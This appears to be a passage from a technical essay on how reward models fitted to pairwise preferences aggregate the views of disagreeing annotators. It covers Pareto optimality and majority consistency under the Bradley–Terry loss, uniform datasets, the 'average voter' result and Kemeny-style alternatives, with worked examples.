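W(x) = λr(x) + (1/m) Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all m candidates y and λ is the strength of the penalty. (The average includes x against itself, counted as half a win.) Apart from the penalty term, the equation makes the win rate that the model predicts for x equal to its actual win rate. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every candidate, so a candidate with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count.

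Pareto optimality (PO) follows because, if everyone prefers x to y, every voter who ranks y above some third candidate also ranks x above that candidate. So x wins at least as often as y against every other candidate, and x always beats y.

If the six-candidate example has two majority voters and one minority voter, and each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, the totals are 10 for a, 9 for a′, 8 for b, 7 for b′, 7 for c′ and 4 for c. So an unrestricted reward puts c′ well above c. It still violates PMC, because b′ and c′ tie even though two thirds of the voters prefer b′.

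A linear reward also has this protection when it can produce any reward differences between the candidates, because the linear fit is then the same as the unrestricted one. This is the case for three candidates in the plane that aren't on one line. With four candidates the guarantee can fail, as Hollender and Kraiczy's own version of the counterexample shows.

However, developers need a reward model to score responses that nobody has compared, and an unrestricted reward can't do that. Satisfying PO also doesn't make the Borda count fair in other respects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward for that information is therefore low, even if poorer students need it much more than richer students mind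 seeing it. This doesn't violate PO, because the two groups disagree.

### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove two theorems that present obstacles to designing a reward flexible enough to satisfy PO but structured enough to score new responses. Both theorems assume that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

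Their Theorem 1 shows that PO and PMC can fail even when the reward can be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree k. The counterexample has three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 candidates. Two voters care only about the first feature, x₁, and the third voter cares only about the second feature, x₂. The voters disagree on every pair of candidates except one.

The proof first places both candidates of the agreed pair at the origin and finds the best reward for each candidate, as if any values were allowed. It then places the other candidates on k parallel lines, with k + 1 on each line, so that the linear reward −x₁ − x₂ gives each of them its best value.

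With this arrangement, the reward −x₁ − x₂ is the only optimum. Suppose another polynomial of degree k also gave every candidate its best value. Their difference would be zero at k + 1 points on each line. A polynomial of degree k in one variable can't have k + 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the difference would be zero along all k lines. It would therefore be a constant times the product of the k line equations. The difference must also be zero at the origin, which is on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same.

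If one candidate of the agreed pair moves from the origin to (δ, δ), all three voters prefer it to the one still at the origin. But when δ is small enough, the fitted polynomial is still close to −x₁ − x₂, so it gives the moved candidate a reward of about −2δ, which is lower than the other's.

The best fit penalises both features, even though no voter wants less of either, because on each line a one-point gain in the first feature comes with a two-point loss in the second. The reward −x₁ − x₂ therefore rises with the first feature along the line, which is what the majority wants. If the features were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the more helpful responses in the data were always much less harmless, then penalising harmlessness would predict the majority's choices well. The prediction fails only when one response is better than another in both respects.

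Theorem 3 replaces the polynomials with a small neural network that adds up k ReLU units in one hidden layer. Each unit is zero on one side of a line and linear on the other. The reward is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and k lines can cut the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces. Hollender and Kraiczy show that for every width k ≥ 2, there is a finite bound on the network's weights for which PO can fail.

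The proof again uses up the model's flexibility. It starts with a network whose reward depends only on x₁ + x₂ and has a different slope in each of k parallel strips. Each strip contains three times as many candidates as a network of this size can have pieces, so in any other optimal network, at least one piece must contain three candidates from that strip. Three candidates that aren't on one line determine a linear function, so the other network must have the same slope there. Matching all k slopes takes all k units, leaving none to make a crease between the two near-copies on which the voters agree. The bound on the weights ensures that a best network exists and that it changes only slightly when one candidate moves slightly.

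The construction needs 27 candidates for a network of width two and 1,683 for width ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks of any fixed size on top of a fixed embedding, and then to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

In both theorems, we fix the model first and then make the dataset too large for the model's flexibility. If we fix the dataset instead, a polynomial of high enough degree can give every candidate any reward, and PO holds on those candidates. Real reward models may be closer to this second case. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained models with two to three billion parameters on 80,000 pairs. The theorems therefore don't imply that such a model reverses unanimous preferences in its training data. They do show that making the reward more flexible can't guarantee PO in general, and a model that can fit every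 training pair may still get unseen responses wrong.

### Are near-duplicates a fair test?

Each of these proofs uses a pair of almost identical candidates. A sceptic could say that such pairs are artificial, and that reversing their order hardly matters because the voters are almost indifferent between them.

Near-duplicates occur in practice. Procaccia and colleagues point out that language models usually generate the responses that annotators compare, and that some of these responses are very similar. Two responses may differ only by a synonym. Xie and colleagues describe pairs of programs, one correct and one subtly broken, which are also near-duplicates, though the difference between them is important.

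The worked example also depends less on c and c′ being close than the proof suggests. With δ = 0.5, the fit still ranks c above c′ at ε = 0.4, where the distance from c to c′ is about a third of the distance from c to b. The reversal is gone by ε = 0.5.

The reversal can matter even when c and c′ are close, because a linear reward that ranks c above c′ also ranks c above any candidate further from c in the same direction. Consider a new response at (−10, 5), a hundred times as far from c as c′ is in the table. The majority's reward for it is 5 and the minority's is 10, so everyone prefers it to c. The fitted reward gives it −3.8 and ranks it below c. A small error in comparing two training examples can therefore become a large error in comparing later responses.

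The reward fitted to a, b and c alone already makes this mistake, but in that case the unanimous preference can't be inferred from the rankings. Voters at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would have ranked a, b and c in the same two ways, and they disagree about (−10, 5). Adding c′ supplies the missing evidence that everyone wants to move in this direction, but the fitted reward still reverses that preference because c and c′ are close together.

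Hollender and Kraiczy also give a counterexample that doesn't need a special pair of near-copies. The comparisons point in all directions equally often but are slightly longer in some directions than in others. Two voters have almost opposite vectors and almost equal weights. The fitted vector lands just outside the range of directions between their vectors, so it reverses a preference they share. This example is extreme in a different way, since the two voters agree on very little.

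The best argument for not worrying about these reversals is that among thousands of annotators, someone will usually prefer the other response, and PO then imposes no requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this and consider the axiom more relevant when the voters are a few written principles. One response can easily be better under all three of a developer's principles, and the developer would not expect the reward model to score the other higher. Nasipuri and colleagues do find violations with human annotators, in data from a deliberation experiment.

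If short comparisons and uneven coverage cause the reversals, a developer can try changing the comparisons instead of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this restores Pareto optimality for linear rewards in the ideal case, where the comparisons cover all directions equally and have the same length.

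## What does a uniform dataset of comparisons guarantee?

The six-candidate dataset that reversed a unanimous preference was lopsided. When each of its fifteen difference vectors is pointed towards the majority's choice, twelve lie within about 50 degrees of one another, and the other three are very short. In a *uniform dataset*, difference vectors point in all directions equally often, all have length one, and every voter answers every comparison.

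No finite list of comparisons covers every direction, so the total loss becomes an integral instead of a sum. Hollender and Kraiczy define it as

L(θ) = Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(−⟨θ, x⟩) dx,

where the integral for voter i runs over all vectors x of length one with ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0. With two features these x form half a circle, and with more features they form half a sphere, centred on the voter vector. They are the directions that voter i prefers. For each of them, −⟨θ, x⟩ is the reward of the rejected option minus the reward of the chosen one, so ℓ penalises the same quantity as before. The dx means that equal areas of the sphere count equally.

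A more general dataset has a length R(x) and a density ρ(x) for each direction x, and the term inside the integral becomes ℓ(−⟨θ, R(x)x⟩)ρ(x). The uniform dataset is the case where R = 1 and ρ is constant.

A developer can easily give the difference vectors equal lengths by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. This turns (−1, 2) into (−0.45, 0.89) without changing any linear voter's answer. Uniform directions are harder to arrange, because someone has to find pairs of responses that differ in each direction. Ge and colleagues (2026) assume that such pairs exist. Nasipuri and colleagues object that the approach requires control over how the developer samples comparisons, and they instead take the comparisons as given.

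### Unanimity on pairs that nobody compared

So far, Pareto optimality (PO) has applied only to candidates in the dataset. Because a linear voter's answer depends only on the direction of the difference vector, Hollender and Kraiczy restate PO in terms of directions. A vector θ satisfies PO over all directions if ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 for every direction x such that ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ > 0 for all voters i.

PO over all directions is a stronger requirement than the original axiom. For example, the reward fitted to a, b and c alone satisfies the original axiom because the voters disagree on all three pairs. But it violates PO over all directions because it reverses the voters' shared preference for (−10, 5).

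Uniform data always reveals the shared preference, unlike the rankings of those three candidates. Two voters with different directions prefer different half-spheres, so each voter's answers determine their direction.

If there is a direction that all voters prefer, θ satisfies PO over all directions exactly when it is a sum of the voter vectors with non-negative weights, not all zero. Such a sum satisfies PO because, for any direction x that all voters prefer, ⟨θ, x⟩ is a sum of terms that are positive or zero, with at least one positive. Conversely, if θ is not such a sum, a hyperplane through the origin separates θ from all the voter vectors. This gives a direction x with ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0 that no voter dislikes. Tilting x slightly towards a direction that everyone prefers makes every voter strictly prefer it while ⟨θ, x⟩ stays negative, so θ violates PO.

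For the chatbot voters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), these sums are the vectors with no negative entries. Under PO over all directions, the group therefore cannot penalise helpfulness or harmlessness. With two features and voters who share some preference, the voter vectors span an arc of less than 180 degrees, and θ must point within that arc.

None of this carries over directly to the polynomial and neural-network rewards discussed earlier. With a nonlinear reward, the reward gap between two candidates depends on their positions as well as their difference vector, so a dataset of directions isn't enough to compute the loss.

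### How often two voters disagree

On a uniform dataset, two voters disagree on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. For example, the voters (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so they disagree on a quarter of comparisons. The voters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, so they disagree on half.

Only the part of x that lies in the plane containing both voter vectors affects either voter's answer, and its direction is uniform around the circle. In that plane, each voter's ties lie on a line perpendicular to their vector, so the two lines cross at the angle α between the vectors. The voters disagree when this part of x falls in either of two opposite wedges of angle α between the lines, which together take up 2α of the 360 degrees.

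Goemans and Williamson (1995) proved this rule in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, where they wanted to split a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. They gave each node a vector and cut the space with a random hyperplane. The probability that the hyperplane separates two nodes is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees.

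Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used the rule to compare objects efficiently. For each object, his method stores one bit per random vector, recording whether the inner product of the two is negative. The share of bits on which two objects differ gives an estimate of the angle between them. The same method works for voters. If two people answer the same 100 random comparisons and disagree on 25, the estimated angle between their vectors is 45 degrees, with a standard error of about 8 degrees.

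The rule also shows how unrepresentative the six-candidate dataset was. Its two voter vectors, (1, 3) and (−1, 0), are 108 degrees apart, so the voters would agree on 40% of comparisons in uniform data, but they agreed on only 7% of the dataset's fifteen pairs.

### The theorem

Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 4 covers losses, such as the Bradley–Terry loss, that are convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. If at least two voters have different directions, every θ that minimises such a loss on the uniform dataset satisfies PO over all directions.

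This is compatible with the negative theorem that Ge and colleagues proved in 2024, which needs only one dataset with a violation.

The proof first shows that turning θ towards a voter, without changing its length, lowers that voter's loss. Hollender and Kraiczy do this by rotating the sphere, but we can also do it by counting disagreements. For a comparison x, let s be the size of the reward gap, |⟨θ, x⟩|. The penalty is ℓ(−s) if θ agrees with the voter and ℓ(s) if it doesn't. So the voter's total loss has two parts:

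- the loss that θ would have if it agreed with the voter everywhere
- an extra ℓ(s) − ℓ(−s) for each comparison on which they disagree.

The first part depends only on the length of θ, because uniform data is the same in every direction. The second part grows with the angle between θ and the voter. Only the angle matters, so we can fix θ and rotate the voter vector away from it. The comparisons on which they disagree form a wedge, with one side on the hyperplane where θ gives ties. As the voter vector rotates, the other side moves and the wedge widens, adding new disagreements while keeping all the old ones. Each disagreement adds a positive amount, because a loss that never decreases and has a positive slope at zero must have ℓ(s) > ℓ(−s). For the Bradley–Terry loss, the extra penalty is exactly s.

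The next step shows that any θ that violates PO can move closer to every voter at once. Suppose θ isn't zero and every voter prefers some direction x, but ⟨θ, x⟩ is zero or negative. If it is zero, a small tilt of x makes it negative without changing any voter's answer. Now reflect θ in the hyperplane perpendicular to x, where x has length one:

θ′ = θ − 2⟨θ, x⟩x.

A reflection keeps the length the same. The new inner product with voter i is

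⟨θ′, vᵢ⟩ = ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩ − 2⟨θ, x⟩⟨x, vᵢ⟩,

and the last term raises it, because ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative and ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is positive. So θ′ is at a smaller angle to every voter and has a lower loss for every voter, which means that θ was not optimal. (Hollender and Kraiczy stretch θ slightly and add a multiple of x, choosing the amounts so that the length stays the same. The reflection is a shorter route to the same conclusion.)

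We can try this on the faulty fit from the six-candidate example, θ = (0.42, 0.09), which ranked c above c′ although both voters prefer c′. The direction from c to c′, scaled to length one, is (−0.89, 0.45). Reflecting θ gives θ′ = (−0.18, 0.39).

| Reward vector | Share of uniform comparisons on which it disagrees with the majority's voter, (1, 3) | Share on which it disagrees with the minority's voter, (−1, 0) |
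|---|---|---|
| θ = (0.42, 0.09) | 33% | 93% |
| θ′ = (−0.18, 0.39) | 24% | 36% |

On uniform data, both groups are better off with θ′. On the original fifteen pairs, switching to θ′ raises the total loss, because θ′ ranks b above a and the dataset has four near-identical versions of that comparison. If two thirds of the voters are at (1, 3) and one third at (−1, 0), the Bradley–Terry fit to uniform data points in the direction of about (−0.19, 0.98), between the two voter vectors.

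It remains to check that a minimum exists and that it isn't θ = 0, which ties all candidates and so violates PO whenever the voters agree on anything. Suppose there is a direction z that every voter prefers, and move θ slightly from 0 towards z. Voter i's loss then changes at a rate of −ℓ′(0) times the integral of ⟨z, x⟩ over the half-sphere that the voter prefers. Ge and colleagues (2026) show that the average of this half-sphere points along the voter vector vᵢ. Rotating around vᵢ leaves the half-sphere and therefore its average unchanged, and only vectors along vᵢ are unchanged by every such rotation. The integral therefore has the same sign as ⟨z, vᵢ⟩, which is positive, so every voter's loss falls. If no such z exists, as with two exactly opposite voters, PO requires nothing.

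### What each assumption does

The total loss has a minimum because making θ longer eventually raises it. Since two voters have different directions, any θ disagrees with at least one of them on a substantial share of comparisons. The penalties on these comparisons grow without limit as θ gets longer, because a convex loss with a positive slope at zero rises at least as fast as a straight line. The rest of the loss can't fall without limit to offset this, because ℓ is bounded below. Without that bound, a minimum may not exist. For example, ℓ(t) = t is convex and always increasing, but unless the voters' preferences cancel exactly, lengthening a suitable θ lowers the total loss without limit.

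If all voters have the same direction, the Bradley–Terry loss also has no minimum, because lengthening θ in that direction always lowers the loss. This is harmless because the best θ of any fixed length points in the voters' direction, by the first step of the proof. In the earlier one-voter example, where the lengths varied, the best θ of a fixed length did not always point in the voter's direction.

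Convexity only helps to guarantee that a minimum exists. The reflection argument doesn't use it, so any minimum of a non-convex loss that meets the other conditions would also satisfy PO.

When the comparisons are uniform, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter. In a non-uniform dataset, a reward can move closer to every voter and still have a higher loss, because it may get a few of the most common or longest comparisons wrong.

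The guarantee holds for any voter weights, because the reflection lowers each voter's loss separately and therefore lowers the weighted total. It also holds for any number of features or voters.

The theorem assumes that each voter's answers follow a linear reward without errors and that the dataset covers the whole sphere. It does not address how many actual comparisons are needed to get close enough to that coverage, which is a sampling question. It also does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency (PMC), which Hollender and Kraiczy prove can still fail on uniform data.

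### Uniform directions with unequal lengths

The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, required only that the data cover the embedding space uniformly for loss-based rules to "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". The November version limits the result to PO and adds the condition on lengths. It also contains Proposition 1, the counterexample with two nearly opposite voters mentioned earlier, whose proof Hollender and Kraiczy completed with GPT-6.

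There are two features. The directions of the comparisons are uniformly distributed, but the length of each comparison is the distance from the origin to an ellipse in that direction.

Suppose an ellipse is twice as tall as it is wide, so that vertical comparisons have length two and horizontal ones have length one. If 60% of voters are at 45 degrees and 40% are at 224 degrees, the two groups are 179 degrees apart, so by the angle rule they agree on one comparison in 180. Both groups prefer the directions between 134 and 135 degrees.

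To satisfy PO, the fitted vector has to lie between 45 and 224 degrees. It would be at about 47 degrees if all lengths were equal, but with the elliptical lengths it is at about 40 degrees. It then has a positive inner product only with directions up to 130 degrees, so it reverses every preference the two groups share.

The lengths of the comparisons change the direction of the fitted vector because nearly every comparison splits the voters 60 to 40. With that split, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whatever the comparison's length. A vertical comparison is twice as long, so it reaches this gap with half the weight on the second feature. The fit therefore puts less weight on that feature and turns towards the horizontal. A turn of seven degrees is enough to take the fit outside the allowed range, because the majority's voter vector is at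 the edge of that range and the fit was only two degrees inside it.

Earlier, long comparisons pulled θ towards themselves because θ's length was limited. Here they reduce the weight on their own feature, because a long comparison needs a small weight to produce the small reward gap that a near-even split requires. So a developer can't correct for the length of comparisons by assuming that long ones always skew θ in the same direction.

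Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even a very slight stretch causes a violation for some pair of voters, so Theorem 4 cannot be extended to slightly stretched datasets for all electorates. But the voters have to be very close to opposite. With the same ellipse and weights, moving the second group from 224 degrees to 220 puts the fit at about 48 degrees, and PO holds.

Unequal lengths do no harm when they have nothing to do with direction. Suppose each comparison has a random length T, drawn from the same bounded distribution for every direction and every voter. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that we can average the penalty over T to get a new loss,

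ℓ̃(t) = E[ℓ(Tt)],

which is still convex, nondecreasing and bounded below, with a slope at zero of E[T]ℓ′(0). Theorem 4 then applies to the new loss. The proof treats each voter's loss separately, so the distribution of lengths could even differ from one voter to another.

This widens the range of datasets that the theorem covers. If a very large number of candidates form a round cloud, with the same density in every direction from its centre, comparing random pairs of them gives difference vectors of many lengths. But at every length, the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so PO holds in the limit.

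### Uniform in some coordinate system

Whether a dataset is uniform depends on the units of its features. If a developer starts scoring harmlessness out of 10 instead of out of 5, the harmlessness component of every difference vector doubles, and directions that were uniform now cluster around the harmlessness axis. Embeddings have the same problem, because nothing about a language model makes one set of coordinates more natural than another. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has a meaningful reference for judging the balance of the data.

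For PO the answer matters less than it seems. The following argument is not in their paper, but it takes only one line of algebra. Suppose the actual difference vectors are y = Mx, where the vectors x form a uniform dataset and M is an invertible matrix. Then for any voter v,

⟨v, y⟩ = ⟨v, Mx⟩ = ⟨Mᵀv, x⟩,

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. So the voter v answers the comparison y exactly as a voter Mᵀv would answer x. In the same way, the reward θ gives y the gap that the reward Mᵀθ gives x. Minimising the loss on the actual data is therefore the same problem as minimising it on the uniform data with the transformed voters.

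By Theorem 4, the best Mᵀθ satisfies PO for the voters Mᵀvᵢ. If every original voter prefers y, then every transformed voter prefers x, so x has a positive gap under Mᵀθ, and y has the same gap under θ. So θ satisfies PO for the original voters too. The comparisons only need to be uniform in some linear coordinate system, and the developer doesn't need to know which one.

This is consistent with Proposition 1, where the lengths follow an ellipse but the directions stay evenly spread. A linear map can turn a circle into an ellipse, but it also changes how often each direction occurs. If we stretch a circle to twice its height, vertical comparisons become twice as long as horizontal ones, and also four times as common because the points crowd towards the top and bottom. No linear map can therefore produce the dataset in Proposition 1 from a uniform one.

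The same two groups of voters, 60% at 45 degrees and 40% at 224 degrees, show the effect:

| Dataset | Length of vertical comparisons relative to horizontal | Frequency of vertical comparisons relative to horizontal | Direction of the fit | PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | equal | equal | 47° | holds |
| Elliptical lengths, uniform directions | 2 times | equal | 40° | fails |
| Stretched circle | 2 times | 4 times | 47° | holds |

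Dividing every difference vector by its length can make a dataset worse. Equal lengths help only if the directions are uniform in the same coordinates. If a developer normalises the stretched circle this way, all lengths become equal, but vertical comparisons are still four times as common. Suppose the minority is at 226 degrees instead of 224. PO then requires the fit to lie on the shorter arc between the two groups, which runs clockwise from 45 degrees. The fit to the normalised data is at about 49 degrees, so it violates PO, while the fit to the original stretched circle satisfies it.

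Together with the argument about random lengths, this argument also covers normally distributed difference vectors. If the distribution varies in every direction, a linear map can transform the vectors so that their direction is uniform and independent of their length. The vectors can be arbitrarily long, but the averaged Bradley–Terry loss is still finite and meets the conditions of Theorem 4. PO therefore holds however stretched or tilted the distribution is. This includes the limiting case in which a developer draws candidates independently from one normal distribution and compares them in random pairs.

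The argument holds only if the same map works for all voters. If some annotators mostly compare responses on safety and others on style, each group's data might be uniform in its own coordinates but not in any shared ones. The reflection that moves θ closer to one group could then raise the other group's loss.

The coordinates also affect which of the permitted rewards the fit selects. Suppose half the voters are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). On uniform data the fit lies midway between them by symmetry, at 45 degrees. On the stretched circle, the transformed voters are still perpendicular with equal weights, so the fit lies along (1, 1) in the transformed coordinates. In the original coordinates this is (1, 0.5), at 27 degrees. The voters are the same and both fits satisfy PO, but the fit on the stretched circle gives the first feature twice as much weight as the second.

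## Does uniform data yield the average voter or the majority?

Many different rewards can satisfy Pareto optimality (PO). If two thirds of the voters are at (1, 0) and one third at (0, 1), every vector between the two satisfies it, including (1, 0) and (0, 1) themselves. With the Bradley–Terry loss and uniform data, the fitted reward always points in the direction of the *average voter*, the weighted mean of the voter vectors after each is scaled to length one. In this example that direction is (2, 1), and the resulting ranking disagrees with the majority on some comparisons.

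### Why the fit is the average

The calculation combines a gradient formula from Hollender and Kraiczy with a lemma that Ge and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper. Let q(x) be the share of voters who prefer the direction x. The remaining voters prefer −x, so the total loss is proportional to

∫ [q(x) log(1 + e^(−⟨θ, x⟩)) + (1 − q(x)) log(1 + e^⟨θ, x⟩)] dx,

where the integral runs over the whole sphere. When the reward gap ⟨θ, x⟩ grows, the term in brackets changes at the rate σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − q(x), which is the share of voters that the model predicts will choose x minus the share that actually does. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

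∫ x [σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − q(x)] dx = 0.

The integrals of xσ(⟨θ, x⟩) and xq(x) must therefore be equal. The first integral doesn't include the voters' vectors, so rotating the sphere around θ leaves it unchanged. This means it must be parallel to θ, and it points the same way as θ because σ is larger where ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive.

The integral of xq(x) contains no θ. It is a sum over voters, in which each voter contributes the integral of x over the half-sphere of directions they prefer. By Lemma 3.2 of Ge and colleagues, if we average over the whole sphere and count the directions that voter v rejects as zero, the result is exactly c_d · v, where v has length one and

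c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π Γ((d + 1)/2)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant depends only on the number of features d, and is 0.318 for two features, 0.25 for three and about 0.014 for 768. Since the constant is the same for every voter, the contributions add up to a positive multiple of the average voter, so θ must point in the same direction as the average voter. If the average voter is zero, the only solution is θ = 0.

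This explains some of the earlier numbers. With 60% of voters at 45 degrees and 40% at 224 degrees, the fit to uniform data was at 47 degrees, the direction of the weighted mean of the two groups' unit vectors.

The length of θ measures how much the voters agree. In the example of two thirds against one third, the average voter is (0.67, 0.33), with length 0.75, and the fitted θ is about (2.3, 1.2). If the voters moved closer together, the average voter's length would approach one and the length of θ would grow without limit.

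The result is exact for the Bradley–Terry loss because its extra penalty for a disagreement equals the size s of the reward gap. Summing these linear penalties over all directions gives an inner product of θ with the voter vector. For the exponential loss e^t, the extra penalty is e^s − e^(−s), which grows much faster than s. This gives more influence to voters far from θ and, in the example, moves the fit from 27 degrees to about 30, closer to the minority.

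### Strength of preference

The average voter has a simple meaning in terms of rewards. For any candidate φ, the mean of the voters' rewards is the average voter's reward, because

mean of ⟨vᵢ, φ⟩ = ⟨mean of vᵢ, φ⟩.

Ge and colleagues use this to find the candidate with the highest social welfare (average reward). A Bradley–Terry fit to uniform data therefore ranks candidates by social welfare, even though voters only said which of two options they preferred.

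It can do this because each voter's direction shows how much one comparison matters to them relative to another. Take the comparison (1, −3), which gains one point on the first feature and loses three on the second. A voter at (1, 0) gains 1 from it, while a voter at (0, 1) loses 3. If there are two voters at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the total change is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the fitted reward (2, 1) gives the comparison a negative score.

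But rankings don't show how much one *person* cares relative to another. If the minority voter's true vector is (0, 10), the fit stays the same. On the comparison (1, −1), the fitted reward gap is 2 − 1 = 1, in favor of the trade, but the true total is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Scaling every voter's vector to length one may be a fair way to count people equally, but it doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose.

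Voters who point in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. Ge and colleagues describe an electorate with half its voters close to some vector v and the other half close to −v. Whatever v is, the average voter is zero and every comparison splits the voters evenly, so the fitted reward ties all candidates. The fit is therefore the same whether the electorate is divided over the first feature or the second. The difference matters because a candidate who stands out on the disputed feature pleases half the voters and angers the other half, while a candidate who differs only on other features leaves nearly everyone indifferent. Distinguishing these electorates requires more than one answer per voter.

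When opposing voters cancel out, very few people can decide the outcome. If 49% of voters are at (1, 0), 49% at (−1, 0) and 2% at (0, 1), the average voter is (0, 0.02). The group's reward then depends only on the second feature, which 98% of voters don't care about. Majority voting gives the same result here, because the two large groups cancel in every vote and the 2% break the tie.

### The majority loses some comparisons

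When the voters split two thirds to one third, the fitted vector (2, 1) is at an angle of 26.6 degrees to the majority's vector. By the angle rule, the fit therefore gives the opposite result to the majority's on 26.6/180, or 14.8%, of all directions, including the comparison (1, −3). The two groups disagree on half of all directions, so the fit matches the minority on about 30% of the disputed ones, slightly less than the minority's share of the votes.

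Hollender and Kraiczy extend pairwise majority consistency (PMC) to directions in the same way as PO. If some vector prefers every direction that a strict majority of voters prefers, the rule must output it. Here only (1, 0) and its positive multiples meet this condition, so the fit violates PMC.

Theorem 5 shows that PMC fails on uniform data for every strictly convex loss that meets the conditions of Theorem 4. The proof starts with half the voters at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Swapping the two features leaves this electorate unchanged and the best θ is unique, so its two entries must be equal. By the theorem on PO, they are also positive. Moving a few voters from (0, 1) to (1, 0) creates a majority at (1, 0), so PMC requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0). But the best θ changes continuously with the proportions of voters, so it stays close to the diagonal.

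For the Bradley–Terry loss, the average voter gives the stronger result that PMC fails for every minority, however small. If a share p of the voters is at (0, 1) and the rest are at (1, 0), θ points along (1 − p, p). A minority of 1% therefore tilts the reward by 0.6 degrees and wins about 0.3% of all comparisons.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure is a defect. When the share of voters at (1, 0) falls from 51% to 49%, PMC makes the group's reward jump by 90 degrees, while the average voter turns by only about two degrees. They suggest that many applications need a direction between those of the two groups.

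I think that is right when the voters are written principles. — 

A developer who gives "be helpful" 51% of the weight and "be harmless" 49% presumably wants both to count, but under PMC, harmlessness would have no effect wherever the two conflict. When the voters are people, the case is less clear, because many people think a majority is entitled to win.

### Counting disagreements instead

Suppose a developer drops the Bradley–Terry loss and picks the reward that contradicts the fewest answers. On uniform data, by the angle rule, this minimises the weighted sum of the angles to the voters. If θ is β degrees from the majority in the two-group example, the sum is

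(2/3)β + (1/3)(90 − β) = 30 + β/3.

Each degree towards the minority costs more than it saves, so the best choice is β = 0 and the majority gets everything.

This rule always satisfies PMC, because a reward that matches the majority on every comparison minimizes the disagreements on each one, and therefore the total. The rule also satisfies PO on uniform data, because the earlier reflection brings θ closer to every voter and so lowers the sum.

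For ordinary rankings, Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 together with a second rule, which squares each voter's number of disagreements before adding them. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that theorists dismissed the squared rule too quickly. Their example is a website that sorts hotels by giving price a weight of 60%, reviews 30% and location 10%. Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking and ignores the other two criteria, because any ranking with more than half the weight wins.

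The squared rule is a compromise. Lederer and colleagues took six hotels in New Haven whose price and review rankings disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the squared rule's ranking agrees with price on seven of those pairs and with reviews on three. They prove that this proportional split holds for any two rankings, up to rounding. The squared rule is the only rule with this property that also treats candidates symmetrically, changes continuously with the weights in a mild sense, and keeps any ranking that two separate electorates both choose when those electorates merge.

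With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. Lederer and colleagues show that a ranking with weight α differs from the output on at most a fraction √((1 − α)/α) of all pairs. For a ranking with 80% of the weight, this bound is half of all pairs.

On uniform data, the squared rule minimises the sum of the *squared* angles. For the two groups, this sum is (2/3)β² + (1/3)(90 − β)², which is smallest at β = 30, so the minority wins exactly a third of the disputed comparisons. The average voter gives a result close to this when the groups are 90 degrees apart, but the two rules differ more as that angle grows.

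| Angle between the two groups | Angle from the majority to the average voter | Disputed comparisons the minority wins: average voter | Squared angles | Sum of angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.9° | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 90° | 26.6° | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 150° | 23.8° | 16% | 33% | 0% |
| 170° | 9.7° | 6% | 33% | 0% |

The average voter is roughly proportional when the groups are close and nearly majoritarian when they are almost opposite, so the Bradley–Terry fit protects a minority least when the groups disagree most. When the vectors are 170 degrees apart, the minority's vector cancels half of the majority's, and the result still points almost in the majority's direction.

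Which rule is better depends partly on why the voters disagree. Lederer and colleagues note that if each voter has a noisy copy of one true ranking, Kemeny's rule gives the most likely true ranking. They accept majority rule for recovering a true ranking and for elections. The noise argument for majority rule doesn't apply when the voters disagree about values.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three voters are at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, so the average voter is at 30. If the third voter answers as though they were at 90 degrees, the average moves to about 39 degrees, closer to their real opinion. The sum-of-angles rule still returns 30 degrees, because the middle voter is still at 30.

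### When majorities form a cycle

Majority rule may not produce a ranking. For example, it produces none when three candidates P, Q and R are at distance one from the origin, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three voters are at angles of 30, 150 and 270 degrees.

| Voter | Reward for P | Reward for Q | Reward for R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | P, Q, R |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | Q, R, P |
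| 270° | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | R, P, Q |

P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two votes to one. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so PMC does not constrain the result. The voter vectors are evenly spaced around the circle, so the average voter is the zero vector and the Bradley–Terry fit ties the candidates. Under the sum-of-angles rule, the three voters' own vectors tie.

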